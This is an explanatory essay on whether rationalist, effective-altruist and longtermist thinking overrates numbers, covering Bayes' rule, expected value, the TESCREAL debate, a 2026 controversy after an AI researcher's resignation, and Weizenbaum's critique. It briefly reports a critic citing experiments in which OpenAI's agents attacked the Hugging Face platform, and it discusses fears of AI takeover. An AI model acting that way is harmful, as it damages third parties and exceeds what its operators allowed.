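# Whether Rationalist and Longtermist Thinking Overvalues Numbers and Neglects Human Concerns

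## What are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and where do they use numbers?

Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism are overlapping movements whose members use probabilities and calculations to decide what to believe and whom to help. The rationalist community grew around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and its members try to reason better, largely by using probability theory and research on bias. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and research field whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good with given resources. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Critics say people in these movements trust numbers too much and neglect attachment, meaning, justice and people's own say in decisions. Defenders reply that using numbers is how people turn concern for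 others into effective help.

### The rationalist community

The rationalists discussed here belong to a community that goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI). They are distinct from rationalists in the tradition of Descartes, who hold that reason outranks experience as a source of knowledge. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. In those years he argued about superhuman AI on a mailing list called SL4. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he kept losing patience with people who could not think in ways he considered obviously rational, and he tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem. He then did AI safety research himself, made less progress than he wanted, and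 decided to teach people to reason well first so that some of them could later join the research.

In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began writing on Overcoming Bias, a blog about how to bring one's beliefs closer to reality despite overconfidence, wishful thinking and other systematic errors. In February 2009, or early March by the EA Forum's dating, Yudkowsky used his posts to start LessWrong, a community blog where readers could also write. His posts, arranged in a reading order, became known as the Sequences. He also wrote a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction whose hero reasons like a scientist, and it brought in many readers. A separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, developed reasoning techniques and taught them, mostly offline.

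Around 2013 many of LessWrong's main writers, including the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, left for their own blogs. Bloom (2019), in *A brief history of LessWrong*, writes that the site declined so steadily in 2015 and 2016 that some people declared it dead, before a new team took it over in 2017. Since then "the rationalists" has meant a loose network of blogs, meetups and friendships more than a single website.

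Rationalists put numbers on their beliefs. A credence is a degree of belief, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is somewhat more than twice as likely as no rain. A person's credences are well calibrated if things they rate at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. This standard is hard to meet. In a 2024 community survey, about 240 LessWrong readers guessed the number of rail stations in Tokyo and then gave the probability that their guess was within 10% of the truth. The average probability they gave was about 20%, but none of their guesses was that close.

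### Effective altruism

Effective altruism has several roots. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued since the 1970s that people in rich countries are obliged to help those in extreme poverty, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What’s Effective Altruism* (2023) names him as an inspiration for the movement. doc.surf's *Effective altruism*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, describes communities that began to converge in the late 2000s. One formed around GiveWell, which looks for charities backed by good evidence. Another formed around Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. The remaining groups were the LessWrong forum and two institutes working on AI safety and existential risk.

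The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill were central to the Oxford part of this movement. In 2011, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours needed a name for the joint legal body that would let them hire staff. MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, writes that seventeen people chose the name through a democratic process on 3 December 2011. "Rational altruism" and "strategic altruism" also had support, but the group settled on the Centre for Effective Altruism. The founders had not meant the Centre to have a public presence, but the phrase "effective altruism" spread.

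MacAskill defines effective altruism as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and using the findings to try to improve the world. The maximising applies only to resources that someone has already set aside for doing good. The definition leaves open how much a person ought to set aside, and members disagree about this. In a 2017 survey of the movement, 56.5% of respondents thought of effective altruism as a duty or obligation and 37.7% as an opportunity.

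Effective altruists use numbers to measure results. They try to compare causes and charities by how much good an extra dollar or hour would do, whichever country or species benefits. MacAskill credits the community with protecting 6.5 million children from malaria by supplying bednets and sparing 360 million hens from cages, both in 2016. He says effective altruists don't rely only on randomised trials. He points out that nobody can run a trial to find the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries, so researchers have to use other evidence and argument.

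### Longtermism

Longtermists focus on questions like that last one. *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet*, a sceptical forum post, traces concern for the far future to Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which discusses the moral value of far-future lives in connection with human extinction. Before 2017, people with this concern mostly said they were interested in reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's potential value. In October 2017 MacAskill proposed "longtermism" instead, which was easier to say and also covered people who hoped to improve the far future in other ways, such as by changing values or political institutions.

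He first defined longtermism as the view that effects on the very long run matter most to the value of what we do now. He later used the word for the milder claim that the long-term future is *a* key moral priority, and called the stronger claim "strong longtermism", which holds that the long-term future is the dominant consideration in many of today's most important choices. The difference matters in arguments about the movement because a person can accept the mild claim and still spend most of her money on malaria nets.

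The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Longtermism* supports the view with three ideas: future people matter morally, there could be a very large number of them, and people alive now can affect how good or bad the future is. The second and third are partly empirical, and longtermists attach numbers to them. Ord, for instance, puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand. Even small probabilities like this can yield enormous figures when multiplied by the number of people who might otherwise live.

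### Who belongs to which

Critics often group these movements together, sometimes with several others. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan objects that holding one of the views does not commit anyone to the rest. Brennan gives the example of people who work on preventing engineered pandemics and donate a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets.

A rationalist need not be an effective altruist. A person can want accurate beliefs about medicine, investments or politics and have no particular plan to do good with them. Of 265 LessWrong readers who said in a 2024 survey whether they belonged to effective altruism, 69 said yes, 81 said "sorta" and 115 said no. The respondents chose to take the survey, so they may not represent all LessWrong readers.

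Effective altruists do not have to be longtermists. Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, analysed about 1,850 responses from people in the movement. They asked how far people agreed that what matters most in doing good is how our actions affect the very distant future. The average answer was neutral, but few people can have been indifferent, because the answers clustered around agreement and disagreement. The statement is close to strong longtermism, so some people who rejected it may still hold a milder form of longtermism. When asked to divide the movement's resources, respondents on average gave about 37% to near-term causes that help humans, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to near-term causes that help animals.

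Support for longtermist causes is higher among more engaged effective altruists. People who called themselves highly engaged gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human ones, while the less engaged gave 29.7% and 45.8%. A critic who meets effective altruism through its most committed members will therefore encounter more longtermism than is typical of the membership as a whole. People can also worry about AI without being longtermists. One reader commented on the survey's results that many effective altruists expect dangerous AI within ten years, and that this is reason enough to worry for the sake of people already alive. Pedersen and Moss replied that those who agreed with the longtermist statement also tended to give AI a higher priority.

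### Bayes' rule

The main piece of mathematics that rationalists recommend is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a credence when new evidence arrives. Bayesian reasoning means holding credences and revising them this way.

Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 100. A test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy people. If someone tests positive, how likely is she to have the disease?

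Most people's first answer is far too high, because they fix on the 90%. Bayes' rule also takes in how rare the disease was to begin with:

chance of disease, given a positive test = (0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 ÷ 0.0981 ≈ 9%

The top of the fraction is the share of all people who are both ill and test positive. The bottom is the share who test positive for any reason. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency*, a paper on how to teach the interpretation of medical tests, uses the same figures for breast-cancer screening and recommends turning the percentages into counts. In a group of 1,000 women, ten would have cancer, and nine of those would test positive. About 89 of the other 990 would also test positive, so only nine of the roughly 98 women with positive results would have cancer.

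Doctors find this hard too. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, writing for the Association for Psychological Science, reports that physicians' estimates ranged from 1% to 90% when he and a colleague asked them a question of this kind. He tested 160 gynaecologists in 2007 and got the same result. A patient could hear that she almost certainly had cancer, or that she almost certainly did not, depending on which doctor she asked. This is a strong example for defenders of numerical thinking, because the arithmetic spares people needless fear.

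The positive test is still strong evidence. It is ten times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one, so it raises the chance of disease from 1% to 9%. A second positive result, from an independent test of the same quality, would raise it to about 50%. Every input in this example comes from counting patients, but rationalists apply the same reasoning to questions for which nobody has such counts. The starting credence then has to come from another source.

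### Expected value

Deciding what to do requires more than credences, so effective altruists and longtermists often use expected value. They calculate an act's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability, then adding the results.

Suppose a charity can afford one of two programmes. The safe one will certainly save 8 lives. The risky one has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 99% chance of saving nobody. The risky programme's expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10 lives, compared with 8 for the safe one, so anyone who ranks the two by expected value will choose the risky one.

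Ten lives is only an average, though, because the gamble saves either 1,000 people or, most likely, no one. The argument for gambling is easiest to see when the choice comes up many times. A funder who faced it 100 times and always gambled would save 1,000 lives on average, while one who always played safe would save 800. Even then, the gambler would have about a 37% chance of saving no one.

The ranking also depends heavily on the 1% figure. At 0.8% the two programmes tie, and at 0.7% the safe one ranks higher. It would be difficult to defend one of these figures over the others for a project that no one has tried.

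People who choose by expected value alone are called risk-neutral, meaning they would not give up any expected value for more certainty. Effective altruists are less united on this than their reputation suggests. Pedersen and Moss found that respondents were, on average, neither for nor against being "roughly risk-neutral" if that made them more likely to have no impact, though they leaned towards being comfortable supporting low-probability, high-impact projects.

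### Total utilitarianism and impartiality

Calculating an expected value requires deciding how much each outcome is worth. In the charity example, each life counted as one. That was an ethical choice, and it doesn't follow from probability theory or multiplication.

Total utilitarianism is one theory that does supply such values. It is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. If wellbeing came in units, and Ann had 10 and Ben had 4, the total would be 14. A total utilitarian would think it equally good if each of them had 7. She would think it better if a third person, Carla, existed with a wellbeing of 1 and nothing changed for Ann and Ben, because the total would then be 15.

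Impartiality is a weaker requirement. It means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them and wherever or whenever they live. For worlds that contain exactly the same people, MacAskill takes this to mean that two worlds are equally good if they have the same levels of wellbeing and differ only in who has which level. So a world where Ann has 4 and Ben has 10 is as good as one where Ann has 10 and Ben has 4. The principle doesn't apply to comparisons with a world that also contains Carla. It also doesn't determine whether it would be better for Ann and Ben to have 7 each, so an egalitarian who prefers the equal split can be fully impartial.

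A person can use Bayesian reasoning without being a utilitarian. A judge who would never convict an innocent woman, however much good it might do, can still use Bayes' rule to work out how strong a DNA match is as evidence. Expected value is compatible with nearly as many moral views, since a person may count broken promises or inequality as making an outcome worse. Longtermism does not require utilitarianism either. Someone may believe, without adding up anyone's wellbeing, that justice requires us to leave our descendants a habitable planet.

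Effective altruism is closer to utilitarianism, but MacAskill insists that it is not the same. Effective altruists need not think that people must always sacrifice their own interests for a greater benefit to others, that good ends justify any means, or that wellbeing is the only thing of value. He is logically right, but critics who find the movement's atmosphere utilitarian have some basis for that impression. MacAskill reports in a footnote that 52.8% of respondents to the 2017 survey leaned towards utilitarianism and another 12.6% towards other views on which consequences determine what is right, though he warns that some may have misunderstood the terms.

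### Humanistic concerns

MacAskill also acknowledges what the working definition leaves out. He thinks effective altruists are unlikely to support art or biodiversity as ends in themselves, or to correct an injustice if they believe doing something else instead would do more good overall. Critics worry about omissions like these. Their worries fall under five headings, which together can be called humanistic concerns.

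- The worth of particular people and ties. A man spends the afternoon at his father's hospital bed, and it does not occur to him to ask whether a stranger down the corridor needs company more.
- Meaning and feeling. A family holds a funeral, which costs a good deal and cures nobody.
- Judgement informed by history and culture. A nurse who knows that health officials once deceived the people of a village will not begin her vaccination visit there with a leaflet of statistics.
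- Justice. An employer who has held back wages owes them to the workers, even if the same money would do more good at a charity.
- People's say over their own future. Residents want a vote on the road that will run past their houses, and they would want it even if the planners had already picked the best route.

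## What do the critics object to, and who are they?

The first well-known critics of effective altruism were academics responding to its books and essays. In 2015 the philosopher Amia Srinivasan reviewed MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* in the London Review of Books and complained that he had little to say about politics and power. That same year the economist Daron Acemoglu answered an essay by Peter Singer in Boston Review. He worried that when charities take over work that people expect from the state, poor countries may find it harder to build a state their citizens trust. They doubted that effective altruists understood why people were poor or what outside help does to a country, though neither objected to helping the global poor.

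Singer, who had inspired much of effective altruism, made his own early complaint about the longtermists that year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "existential risk" in 2002, had written that people should not fritter away resources on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Singer thought this was "harsh language" for donations to the global poor, according to Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*.

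### From 2021 to 2025

Émile Torres, the philosopher who wrote that Current Affairs article in July 2021, used to be a longtermist. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres recalls being a "true believer" who published dozens of articles defending longtermism and spoke at longtermist institutes. By the end of 2019, Torres had decided that it was bad philosophy and that people who took it literally could use it to justify extreme acts.

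In the 2021 article, Torres attacks turning morality into "an abstract numbers game". Torres took an example from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, who supposed that 100 trillion people might live in the future. On that assumption, lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. Torres then imagined Greaves and MacAskill choosing between two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that lowers the risk of extinction by that amount. Torres wrote that they would have to flip a coin, and hoped that readers would not.

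Torres also quoted a 2013 dissertation by the longtermist Nick Beckstead. Beckstead wrote that it now seemed more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because workers in rich countries innovate and produce more. This was a tentative remark about ripple effects, and effective altruists have continued to buy bednets for children in poor countries. But the passage is alarming even when quoted accurately. Other academics on the left also criticized both movements, including the philosopher Alice Crary, whose essays in the journal *Radical Philosophy* include one titled *The toxic ideology of longtermism*.

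The critics gained a much larger audience when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's largest donors. He had followed MacAskill's advice to "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate the money. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* recounts that a jury convicted him of seven fraud charges in November 2023 and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March. New Humanist, a British magazine, treated his fall as a lesson in the pitfalls of expected value.

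Within weeks of FTX's collapse, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued that the press was looking at the wrong scandal. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Gebru (2022) wrote that effective altruists were now driving the research agenda in AI and had started a race to spread harmful systems, "ironically in the name of 'AI safety.'" Techdirt complained that the movement had changed its purpose. Open Philanthropy, its main funder, made AI safety a priority in 2016, and 80,000 Hours came to rank the existential risk from AI as the world's most pressing problem. But respondents to the 2024 survey still gave slightly more to near-term help for humans than to longtermist causes, so "bait-and-switch" is too strong a term, at least as a description of the membership.

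Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, brought many of these complaints together in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. He wrote about rationalists and longtermists alongside the technology billionaires who hope to settle space and build superhuman AI. He thought much of this future was physically implausible, and that believing in it suited the billionaires.

### TESCREAL

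Becker was one of several writers who treated these groups as parts of a single outlook. Torres and Gebru named that outlook TESCREAL in 2023. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (Mathur 2026, *P(doom)*). Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology, for example by giving them indefinitely long lives. Extropians want to settle space and create many kinds of posthuman minds, and cosmists want nearly the same. Singularitarians expect people to build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Torres and Gebru claim that these groups overlap and grew out of the same traditions and assumptions.

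Brennan objects to this grouping but grants that the label is useful to outsiders. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he expects the technology to wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that people who delay it will be responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that descendants of humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them with Republicans and Democrats, because the first thing a medieval peasant would notice about the two parties is that both want voters to choose their leaders.

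Brennan objects that Torres infers shared beliefs from shared assumptions, and calls the seven views together a dangerous secular religion. Yudkowsky and Andreessen want opposite things from governments, so a reader who knows only that someone is "TESCREAL" can't tell whether that person would ban advanced AI or subsidise it. Torres has supported a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and is much closer to Yudkowsky on this question than Andreessen is.

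Brennan also thinks Torres mistakes thought experiments for plans. Philosophers of every school discuss repugnant cases, and Brennan finds little evidence that longtermists have acted on theirs. Large funders in the movement spend on both present and future people. Torres has written in favour of slowing or halting technological innovation. Brennan replies that this would harm living people far more than anything longtermists have done, though Torres may have stated the view more strongly than they hold it.

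Brennan's reply understates the role of ethics in the disagreement between Torres and the longtermists. Brennan says they disagree mainly about facts, such as how likely AI is to cause extinction, and hardly at all about philosophy. But just before this, Brennan argues that a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction from climate change should worry a longtermist enough to consider banning aeroplanes, and should worry everyone else only a little more than it does now. That difference comes entirely from their ethics, since the facts are the same for both.

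### The wave of September 2026

Until autumn 2026, this was mostly an argument among people who already followed AI or philanthropy. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training large models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he had resigned. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) quotes his warning that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" within the decade. Coxon said that neither company was acting responsibly. His thread had 173 million views by 25 September (Johnston, 2026, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*). Two safety researchers at Google DeepMind also announced that they had left. Journalists began to ask about the researchers' backgrounds, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Coxon had spent formative years in London's rationalist circles.

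Shyam Sankar was among the first to focus on the movement itself. He is chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armies, intelligence agencies and companies. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, an essay in The Free Press, Sankar (2026) called effective altruism the "unseen force" behind talk of AI safety and described it as a utilitarian philosophy that ranks competing needs "through a common calculus". He wrote that people who reason this way end up asking why one country or one species should come first, and why we should value our own children above countless later generations. He gave concern for shrimp as an example of where this reasoning leads.

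His second complaint was about power. He compared effective altruists who warn of doom to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and a right to make others comply. In his view, these effective altruists want to restrict Americans' access to the most important technology of the century. According to *'Attempted Coup'* (Kanchwala, 2026), he also used Bankman-Fried as a warning that talk of saving humanity can hide self-interest. The Free Press's editors presented the essay as a counterweight to warnings about AI catastrophe that they had published in the days before.

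Sankar is right that impartiality is an unusual demand. His example is partly fair, since members of the movement surveyed in 2024 would give about a quarter of its resources to animals. His comparison with Lenin is weaker, because Lenin's party seized power, whereas people who want AI regulated have to persuade elected lawmakers. Sankar's company also has an interest in what those lawmakers decide.

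Josh Marshall, who founded the left-leaning news site Talking Points Memo, wrote as a puzzled outsider and admitted that he didn't know enough to settle how dangerous AI is. In *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*, published there on 17 September, he called the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism a mix of "absurd and nonsensical ideas". He thought effective altruism in its simplest form, choosing charities by careful analysis of what does the most good, was good advice that almost nobody could dispute. But the preoccupation with extinction, often centuries or even millions of years away, bothered him, and he said the number of AI "doomers" from these movements gave him pause.

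The next day, Torres (2026) published a 7,200-word attack, *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. It called the movement a "dangerous cult" and Anthropic "basically an EA organization", whose expected sale of shares would bring effective altruists billions of dollars. Torres blamed the movement's ethics for Bankman-Fried's fraud, and read MacAskill as putting consequences above integrity by allowing people to work for an immoral organisation if it means more money for good charities. Torres also accused effective altruists of hypocrisy for praising modest living but buying an Oxfordshire estate for about $18.5 million. Brennan had already answered part of this criticism, pointing out that 80,000 Hours has consistently advised people against harmful jobs and that members of the movement condemned the fraud.

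The dispute also reached the government. On 16 September an account linked to the Pentagon posted that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country", as Mathur reports, and President Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax.

That autumn, an article by Conn Carroll in the conservative Washington Examiner ran under a headline calling effective altruism the "atheist religion of the global tech elite". After the November midterm elections, Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, announced plans for an "anti-TESCREAL institute" and hoped that young progressives entering Congress would listen to it. On 5 December the economist and charity founder Elizabeth Scharpf published *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (Scharpf, 2026). Despite its harsh headline, the article was a milder rebuke of the movement's claims for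 itself, reminding effective altruists that they had not invented cost-effective philanthropy.

### What the critics disagree about

These critics share a target but agree on little else, and they disagree most about whether advanced AI is dangerous at all. Sankar regards the alarm as unfounded. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, thinks the promise of artificial general intelligence is speculative hype that rests on cult-like beliefs. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, also dismisses superintelligence, but he thinks people who believe in it do real damage. He cites what he calls reckless experiments in the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

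Torres and Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, want people to stop the race to build advanced AI, and they blame effective altruists for taking part in it. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, wants regulation too, but the slow, boring kind that governments applied to drones. Greenwood asks readers to imagine that officials had ignored aviation engineers and paid bloggers to study the danger of superintelligent dogs growing thumbs and flying drones at people. The comparison holds only if superhuman AI is as unlikely as dogs with thumbs, which is the point in dispute.

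The critics also disagree about how effective altruists affect AI development. Gebru says they are speeding it up, while Sankar says they are holding it back. Both are partly right, because a loose movement can include people who build advanced AI in the hope of making it safe as well as people who campaign to halt it. Evidence against one group may therefore not count against the other.

A third disagreement is about loyalty. Sankar objects that effective altruists give no special place to their own country or children. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* similarly complains that they treat the preference for those near and dear to us as a defect left over from evolution. In 2021 Torres had made nearly the opposite objection, that longtermists neglected distant people in poor countries, such as Bangladeshis who might lose their homes to rising seas.

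Some of the critics know the movement well. The blogger Venkatesh Rao had shared readers and friends with the rationalists for nearly twenty years when he wrote *EA Safety* (2026). He says he used to think he could safely ignore them, but changed his mind once they became so influential in AI.

### Discrediting people and refuting claims

Marshall called effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism (which he abbreviates as ERL) absurd, but he cautioned that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine". People with foolish beliefs about the distant future can still be right about AI that exists now. Coxon's warning was about the next few years, so it doesn't depend on longtermism.

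Even so, a speaker's background can matter when listeners have to rely on his word. Duncan makes this case in his history of the rationalist community, which covers abusive experiments and an affection for autocracy. He thinks the history is relevant because people from that community are now asking for public trust. Bayes' rule shows how much difference this should make. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and then hears that a researcher has resigned in alarm. If such a resignation is twice as likely when the danger is real, her estimate should rise to about 18%. She then learns that the researcher had belonged for years to a group whose members would have raised the alarm whether or not the danger was real. The resignation is no longer evidence, so she should return to 10%, but she would need evidence about AI to go lower.

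Many of the attacks on Coxon went further than this without offering such evidence, and they also conflicted. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria everyone else loses* complained that he was new to Anthropic, held no senior post and lacked an impressive technical background. But in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) called him "the real thing technically", with a silver medal from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Goertzel objected instead that Coxon had feared AI before he joined the companies, and had help from a network that knew how to use the media. If Coxon already feared AI, he did not change his mind because of what he saw at work, and his resignation is weaker evidence than it first appeared. Goertzel also reports that Coxon left two months before his shares vested, which makes greed an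 unlikely motive.

Defenders of AI safety also question their critics' motives. Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI, and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including the claim that effective altruism is a "doomer cult". All nine spiked just after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House, though others had no known ties. Johnston chose accounts because they were part of the backlash, so his figures don't measure how much of the public's scepticism the industry produced. He also concedes that well-funded groups promote the warnings. If Sankar's employer gains from light regulation, that is a reason to check his claims about impartiality, but they may still be correct.

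The psychologist Steven Pinker and the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander quarrelled about AI in October. Alexander accused Pinker of attacking people on social media. Pinker denied it and listed his reasons for thinking that AI might not be so dangerous. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable but agreed to respond to those reasons. In November Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguished AI safety from AI doom. That distinction gives the two sides a substantive issue to argue about, since a person can want engineers to make AI safe and still doubt that it will kill everyone.

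### Seven charges

Much of the 2026 coverage concerned cults, country houses and media campaigns. Seven charges about how these movements think underlie that coverage and also appear in the older philosophical criticism.

- Rationalists picture the mind as a faulty calculating machine, and so misunderstand feeling and judgement.
- Effective altruists add up welfare across people and lose sight of the individual, whose suffering is not cancelled by someone else's gain.
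- They rank very different goods on one scale, though no such scale exists.
- They invent probabilities for events about which nobody has data, and then rely on them as if they were measurements.
- They let a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh almost anything they could do for people now.
- They favour what they can count and overlook the rest, including political power, as Srinivasan complained, and the harm that aid can do, as the philosopher Leif Wenar argued in 2024.
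- They care about the total welfare in the universe more than about human beings, and so could accept a future in which AI replaces humanity.

A person can accept some of these seven charges and reject others. Sankar uses "common calculus" to object to the single scale, and he could make the same complaint about someone who never uses a probability. Torres uses the two buttons to object to reasoning from tiny chances, and that objection would apply even if everyone agreed on how to measure welfare. Someone could reject all seven charges and still agree with Scharpf, because a charity founder who says cost-effectiveness is an older idea is hardly objecting to counting.

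Critics say that longtermists sacrifice too much to prevent human extinction, and also that they would let humanity disappear. These charges look contradictory, but Torres, who made both in 2021, had a way to reconcile them. In Torres's account, Bostrom wants to protect the "potential" of intelligent life that began on Earth, and fulfilling it would include replacing humanity with a superior posthuman species. Someone with that goal would try hard to prevent extinction now and might not mind if humans were later replaced. The charges are therefore compatible only when aimed at people who hold the goal Torres attributes to Bostrom, and many longtermists may simply want human beings to exist in a thousand years.

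## Does rationalist culture leave room for feeling, judgement and the humanities?

Many rationalists talk about the mind as if it were a piece of equipment. Yudkowsky writes that people run on "corrupted hardware", and participants at the Center for Applied Rationality's workshops listed the "bugs" in their lives before learning techniques for fixing them. Critics think this vocabulary reflects a mistaken picture of the mind as a faulty calculating machine, with feelings and hunches as malfunctions. They say people who picture the mind this way will see little use in novels, history or long experience, from which most of us learn to judge.

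Some remarks from inside the movements fit this description. A reader commenting on LessWrong's *Summary of The Straw Vulcan* wrote that beauty, love and joy are "concrete and measurable; you just fail at it". Ever Not Quite's *Control Group*, a critical essay on effective altruism, quotes the movement's handbook, which warns about moral intuitions influenced by "non-rational mechanisms and emotions". But these two examples are weak evidence about movements of thousands of people.

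### Weizenbaum on calculation and judgement

The charge is older than the rationalist community. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that held simple typed conversations. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's own words into questions. If a user complained about "everybody", the program could ask who in particular she was thinking of. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. He explained how the program worked, but people still confided in it, and their emotional involvement startled him.

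His 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* grew partly out of this experience. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, a computation that could eventually be programmed, from choosing, which requires judgement. Judgement can take in emotions and other non-mathematical factors. For instance, a hospital can compute which of two patients is more likely to survive a transplant, but people have to choose whether those odds should determine who gets the organ.

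Weizenbaum thought computers might get some such questions right. *The Limits of Computation*, a scholarly article about ELIZA, quotes his view that a computer might make a correct judicial decision, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He had fled Nazi Germany with his parents at 13. He also drew on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that American policymakers in the Vietnam years "did not judge; they calculated".

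Most of Weizenbaum's argument is about handing decisions to machines, so it applies only indirectly to rationalists, since someone who estimates a probability in her head still decides for herself. But he also feared that computers would strengthen people's "ever more mechanistic image" of themselves, until they believed reason was nothing more than calculation. Critics of the rationalists think this has happened.

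Ever Not Quite makes a similar argument about ethics and traces the habit to 1725. That year Francis Hutcheson, the philosopher who wrote that the best action brings the greatest happiness to the greatest number, published formulas for virtue. In one formula, the good a person does equals her benevolence plus her self-love, multiplied by her ability. If she does 8 units of good, 2 of them from self-interest, and her ability is 2, then her benevolence is (8 − 2) ÷ 2 = 3. The essay compares this with a scale MacAskill uses for how well a life goes, from −100 to +100, though it grants that he is less carried away than Hutcheson was.

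The essay's main objection comes from the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who thinks a good life depends on "resonance", a relationship in which something affects us and we respond without controlling it. A friend can surprise us, and so can a poem we have not fully understood. According to Rosa, the more we manage the world, the less it moves us. Ever Not Quite calls the modern bargain "a more humane world in exchange for a less human one". It concludes that longtermists want future people to have lives with resonance but plan to secure them by supervising the whole of history.

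That conclusion goes further than Rosa's idea supports. Someone who works to prevent a pandemic is trying to control a virus, and the people she protects can still surprise one another. The essay praises effective altruists' work on health and pandemics and says their priorities deserve attention. Its criticism is stronger against longtermists who hope to choose the stable state society eventually settles into, because that would mean controlling people too.

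### The research on bias

Rationalists took their low opinion of intuition from psychologists, above all Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. From the early 1970s, Kahneman and Tversky studied heuristics, the mental shortcuts people use to make judgements, and biases, the systematic errors that result. Later researchers in this tradition also studied scope neglect, the tendency to care hardly more about many victims than about a few.

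In their best-known experiment, published in 1983, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If 5 in 100 women like Linda were bank tellers and 4 of those 5 were feminists, the probabilities would be 5% and 4%.

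Tversky and Kahneman thought people had judged by resemblance, since Linda sounds like a feminist and not like a bank teller. This worries rationalists because the same error makes detailed predictions persuasive. "A dispute over fishing rights will lead to war" sounds more convincing than "there will be a war", but it has to be less likely.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thought the students were less foolish than they seemed. In ordinary speech "probable" can mean "believable", and listeners assume that a speaker who describes Linda's politics has a reason for doing so. In 1988 another psychologist, Klaus Fiedler, asked instead how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, and the error rate fell from 91% to 22%. Wording doesn't explain all the errors, though. Tversky and Kahneman had also asked people which statement they would rather bet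 on, and 56% still picked the feminist bank teller.

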